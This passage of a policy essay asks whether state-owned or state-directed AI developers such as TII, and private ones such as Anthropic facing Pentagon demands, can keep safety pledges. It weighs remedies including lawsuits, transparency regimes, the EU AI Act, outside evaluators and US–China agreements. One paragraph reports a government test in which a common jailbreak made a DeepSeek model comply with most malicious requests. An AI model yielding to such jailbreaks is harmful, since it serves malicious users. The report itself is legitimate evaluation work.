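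The government also found Anthropic hard to do without, an advantage that a developer with an ordinary product could not have counted on. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's Mythos model, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it.

Suing quickly protected Anthropic in one court, where Lin suspended the measures 17 days after the company filed its case. The suit also brought out the emails, the draft contract language and Michael's memorandum, which is why so much is known about the dispute. However, Fox News reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the D.C. Circuit's April decision "a resounding victory for military readiness". The September ruling left the company shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face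 years of appeals.

The option of suing changes the calculation in the earlier model. The private firm in that example had 9 to lose from breaking its pledge, and gave in because keeping it cost 11 (6 for compliance and 5 for the government's penalty). Suppose that it can sue, and that a court will cancel the penalty with probability q. The expected penalty falls to 5(1 − q), and the firm keeps its pledge if 6 + 5(1 − q) is no more than 9, which means that q must be at least 0.4. (This ignores legal fees and the damage done while the case continues.)

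The D.C. Circuit's ruling lowers q, the chance of winning in court, for every company that sells to the Pentagon. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected cost of keeping the pledge would rise from 8.5 to 10, and the firm would give in. A state-owned firm that cannot sue its owner has a q of zero, so the ruling narrows the difference between state-owned and private firms, at least for defence work.

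Because Hegseth's demand became public, Anthropic could show customers and employees that it was keeping its word, which GNI members under secret surveillance orders could not do. But if Lin is right about the government's motive, speaking out also provoked the harshest measures. She thought the record plausibly supported the view that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public.

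Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. A contractor with that fear may still refuse a demand, but it will probably do so privately, which will make it much harder for outsiders to tell whether it refused or complied.

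## What would make a commitment hold for a developer under state direction?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it could sue and because the government could not dismiss its managers. TII has neither protection, so anything that holds it to a pledge must also influence its government. How hard that is depends on what the government wants. A government that owns a firm may not care whether the firm keeps its pledge, may want the next model soon and be reluctant to accept delays, or may knowingly order the firm to break the pledge. Governments can take the same attitudes to firms they do not own.

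### Having the state sign too

The British government launched the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) in 2002. Under it, oil, gas and mining companies promise to publish what they pay a government, the government promises to publish what it receives, and an independent administrator compares the figures. More than 50 countries take part, and in each one a group of officials, companies and campaigners oversees the work.

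The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) has special rules for state-owned companies, because a government could otherwise hide revenue inside its own oil company. The government must disclose its stakes, its loans and guarantees to the company, and the profits it lets the company keep. The company must report what it transfers to the government and what it spends on the state's behalf, such as fuel subsidies. These rules can embarrass a state-owned firm. In 2017 Nigeria's EITI body reported that the national oil company and its subsidiary had failed to hand over more than $20 billion.

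An international board of governments, companies and campaigners checks each country every few years. It can suspend a country that misses deadlines, makes too little progress or stops campaigners from taking part freely, and can eventually remove it.

Azerbaijan was the first country to pass the checks, in 2009. Its government later prosecuted some campaigners and froze campaigners' bank accounts, and in 2015 the board downgraded it. On 9 March 2017 the board suspended Azerbaijan because campaigners still faced legal obstacles, and the country left the next day. That October the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a $500 million loan for a pipeline project carrying Azerbaijani gas to Europe, so leaving did not cut the country off from foreign lenders.

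Democracies leave too. The United States stopped implementing EITI in November 2017, saying the standard did not fit American law. But some governments evidently value membership. Niger left in 2017 and rejoined in 2020, and Gabon returned in 2021, eight years after the board removed it.

Evaluations of EITI's wider effects are mostly disappointing. In 2016, the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues found that the first 16 countries to pass EITI's checks did no better afterward than before, and no better than other countries, on most measures of governance and development. They blamed EITI's narrow remit and voluntary nature, among other things. Caitlin Corrigan was somewhat more positive in 2014, finding that resource wealth did less damage to incomes and the rule of law in EITI countries, though she saw little effect on corruption. Both comparisons are difficult because countries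 often join when their governance is poor or a lender is pressing them.

AI has no equivalent of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). The UAE and Saudi Arabia signed a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit, but they did not promise in it to leave a developer's safety decisions alone, and nobody can suspend a country for ignoring it. An EITI for AI would require Abu Dhabi to disclose any instruction it gave TII about releasing a model, and to let people in the UAE who are outside government question that disclosure. The second requirement may be harder to meet, because campaigners there have far less freedom than those in Nigeria.

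A state that wants its firms to break the rules can withdraw, as Azerbaijan did, and the firms cannot stop it. Public withdrawal is still slightly better than a secret override. If the rules are strict enough, the government has to either obey them or leave publicly, and if it leaves, everyone knows that its developers' promises are worth less.

### Putting the owner's expectations in writing

The OECD's guidelines for state-owned enterprises, last revised in 2024, set out how a government should act as a shareholder. It should publish an ownership policy that explains why it owns each company and what it expects, then leave daily management to the company and let the board do its job. If it wants the company to do something for public policy that an ordinary business would not, it should say so openly and disclose the cost. The guidelines are not binding, and neither China nor any Gulf state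 belongs to the OECD.

Norway follows this model closely. It expects its companies to lead their industries in responsible business, including on human rights. Norwegian company law leaves management to the board, and the state makes binding decisions as a shareholder only at the general meeting. Ministries also hold regular informal meetings with the companies, where officials can express opinions but not give orders.

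A written policy helps most when the owner would otherwise not think about the pledge. A line in TII's mandate would probably have been enough to get it to publish a safety framework, though that is a modest result. Since 2008, Sweden has required its state-owned companies to publish sustainability reports to an international standard. A study for the Swedish government by Borglund, Frostenson and Windell found that companies became more aware of sustainability and better organised, but the effect on what they did was less clear.

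An owner in a hurry tells its managers both to keep the safety commitment and to move fast, and they will usually follow whichever instruction affects their careers. Written policies also don't cover informal conversations. Norway's government published its general expectations of Telenor but would not show parliament what it had discussed with the company about Myanmar.

A developer's safety policy offers almost no protection if the state that owns the firm orders a breach, because the state can rewrite the policy. A government can pass a law that makes this more awkward. Under New Zealand's State-Owned Enterprises Act of 1986, ministers who direct a state company to change its statement of corporate intent must do so in writing and put a copy before parliament. A similar rule for AI would still allow the order but would prevent the government from pretending that the firm had made the decision.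 It would only work in a country whose parliament could challenge the government over such orders.

### Turning pledges into law

A law can replace the weak penalties behind a pledge with fines or a ban on sales. Some Chinese industry pledges may have contributed to binding rules. The two laws closest to the Seoul commitments are the European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California's SB 53.

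The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, but signing its code of practice is optional. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese or Gulf developer was on the list, not even G42, which had published a framework under the Seoul commitments.

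A company that stays out of the code is still subject to the act, but its models may be too small to trigger the act's safety duties, which begin at 10^25 training operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. Falcon 180B, which TII released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, well under half the threshold. TII's recent models are far smaller. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Newer Chinese models may exceed the threshold, and the European Commission can also apply the duties to a smaller model that it considers risky enough.

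California's law covers fewer developers. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. TII's training runs fall far below the computing threshold. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so whether the law covers it depends on the size of its training runs and on whether a California court would claim authority over the company.

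Enforcement is at an early stage. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. The accusation was possible only because the law allows fines for companies that don't follow their own frameworks.

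An earlier dispute shows how a foreign developer may respond. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its use of personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

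Foreign law can hold a developer to its promise even when its own government objects, but only for products the developer wants to sell abroad. If Abu Dhabi used a dangerous TII model only at home, European officials would have no authority over it. The EU AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which are the uses a government is most likely to insist on.

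A home country's law depends even more on the government's co-operation. California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish under it to protect national security. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, shields companies from penalties for obeying an order under it, so such an order might protect a developer from California's fines. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California can resist that in a way that no Chinese province or Gulf ministry could, but a federal government determined to have a model has several ways around the state's law.

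### Disclosure that outsiders can check

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would watch how a company follows its safety rules. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

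An auditor inside a company could notice before a model's release that the company had skipped a test or moved a threshold, which would be a large improvement on reading the framework afterwards. But the company still decides who gets access and what they see. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said such audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the details. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) likewise thought the two companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

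The proposal does not address the possibility that a government directing the developer will classify the work and exclude the evaluators. This is a realistic concern in the United States, where the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on classified networks. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues that such arrangements are moving leading research into places where oversight is harder. At TII, the owner could cancel the evaluators' badges. If the agreement required evaluators to announce when they lost access, the public would at least learn that something had changed.

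Outsiders can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission. In September 2025 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The centre belongs to the department that runs American export controls on China, so readers had reason to want an independent check, which anyone could run because the weights were public. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could have prevented the testing, but it came after release, when it was too late to withhold the model.

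Mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's test results, would let a developer use one set of tests in several markets. It would lower the cost of compliance and make it harder for a friendly home laboratory to approve a model without proper scrutiny, since other members could reject that laboratory's work. In computer security, about 30 countries already recognise each other's product certificates under the Common Criteria, but since 2014 they have generally done so only for fairly light examinations. Governments still prefer to rely on their own laboratories for products that matter more, and they would probably do the same for a model that might help with biological weapons. Government AI-testing institutes from several countries formed a network in 2024 and have run joint exercises, but neither China nor the UAE was a founding member.

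A developer's safety framework could also include a published yearly count of government orders that conflict with its pledge, such as orders to skip a test, loosen a threshold or release a model it had rejected. None of the AI pledges requires this, and it would take little effort in a year without such orders. Internet companies have published similar figures on demands for data for more than a decade. But American law lets them report national-security orders only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, so a company that received none can look the same as one that received hundreds. Telenor stopped reporting in Myanmar when publication could have endangered its staff.

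Disclosure works well when a developer might break a commitment through neglect. It works reasonably well when the cause is haste, because a manager can tell an impatient minister that outsiders will notice. If the government orders the developer to break a commitment and keep quiet about it, disclosure works only where evidence exists beyond that government's reach.

### Agreement between governments

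A government often wants speed because it fears a rival will get ahead. An agreement with the rival could reduce that fear and make the government less likely to want the developer to break its commitment.

American developers have been asking for something like this since June 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far AI already speeds up its own development, Anthropic offered to support a pause on the condition that several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would "agree to stop under the same conditions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. The four largest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping.

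Amodei described four possible agreements between governments, from the easiest to the hardest, as Huamani and Chan report:

1. Ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. Limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves.
4. Slow or pause AI development as a whole.

On 6 December, Anthropic's CEO repeated that the United States should not pause alone. He called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) adds that the freeze would have to be verifiable.

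A firm gives up little by making these offers while nobody expects the condition to be met. The Fudan analysis points out that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before its June report and released two advanced models five days after it. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the September proposals an attempt to keep market dominance. A state newspaper could be expected to say this, but Beijing has other reasons for suspicion. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

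A developer can be sincere when it offers to pause only if its rivals do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing is worth 10 to the developer if its rivals also pause and −6 if they don't. Carrying on is worth 4 if they pause and 0 if they don't. If q is the chance that the rivals pause, the expected value is 16q − 6 for pausing and 4q for carrying on, so the developer should pause if q is at least 0.5. At a "very low" chance of 0.1, even a developer that badly wants a joint pause should carry on. Verification could change its decision by making the rivals' promise more believable.

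The US and China have agreed on much less than a pause. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After President Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments confirmed an incident channel and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Beijing called it the AI dialogue (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

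Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This is close to the second of Amodei's four agreements, but exchanging advice is much weaker than requiring tests. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the official statements and found that, a week after Bessent's speech, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

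Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

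The law professor Peter Salib (2026) doubts that goodwill will produce a slowdown. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, or it might convince Beijing that the talks are another way to hold it back.

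Verification is the other obstacle. Fudan's analysts argue that missile silos are easy to see from outside, while companies can train models secretly in private data centres. They also think AI research is too widely spread for any pause to cover everyone. That second objection is weaker for the most advanced models, because training them has usually taken many scarce chips and a lot of electricity. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country could use alone and others that need both governments to co-operate. The monitoring system that G42 is building for its American partners is a small trial of the co-operative kind, though it checks who uses the chips, not whether a model is safe.

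Two Cold War treaties show how much verification matters when a state wants to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme through a state organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat's scientists worked for the government that had signed the treaty, so their position was much like TII's. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let each side inspect the other's sites, and by 1991 the two had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating the treaty, but it had removed a whole class of weapons for decades, and both governments knew it was working.

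State control could make such an agreement easier to carry out. Beijing can tell Zhipu or China Mobile to stop, and the June order to Anthropic showed that Washington can halt a private developer's models too. A pause the companies arranged among themselves would be less secure, because either government could order its own firms to start again.

### Which remedy survives which conflict

The table ranks the remedies, strongest first, by how well they hold when an owner orders a breach. Foreign and domestic law are listed separately because they differ so much on this point.

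| Remedy | Indifferent owner | Owner in a hurry | Owner who orders a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between governments, with inspections | Works, but is far more than the problem needs | Works best, because it reduces the reason to hurry | Can detect a breach and threaten a response |
| Foreign law | Works if the firm sells there | Works if the firm sells there | Protects the foreign market, but not people at home |
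| Disclosure that outsiders can check | Works | Often works | Works only on evidence the government cannot hide |
| Domestic law | Works | Works if the regulator is independent | Works only if courts can overrule the government |
| The state's own signature | Works fairly well | Weak | The state leaves, though publicly |
| The owner's written policy | Works, and is the cheapest | Weak | Fails, because the owner can rewrite it |

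This ranking is a judgement, and the middle rows could change places. Domestic law would move up in a country with strong courts, and disclosure would move down if developers stopped releasing weights. The top remedy does not exist for AI, but those at the bottom are available now. Where the owner is indifferent, as TII's may be, a sentence in the institute's mandate would achieve more this year than the talks between Washington and Beijing.

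Combining remedies helps with the harder cases. In the earlier model, an owner's penalty of 5 for refusing would raise the state firm's loss from keeping its pledge to 11. If outside testing raised the chance of detection to 0.9, the sanction would have to double from 5 to 10 before the firm lost as much by breaking the pledge as by keeping it (2 for reputation + 0.9 × 10 = 11). Losing access to American chips might be that serious for G42, if Washington cared about the pledge. TII gives many of its models away and has much less to lose abroad, so better testing would mostly show the world that it had broken its pledge.
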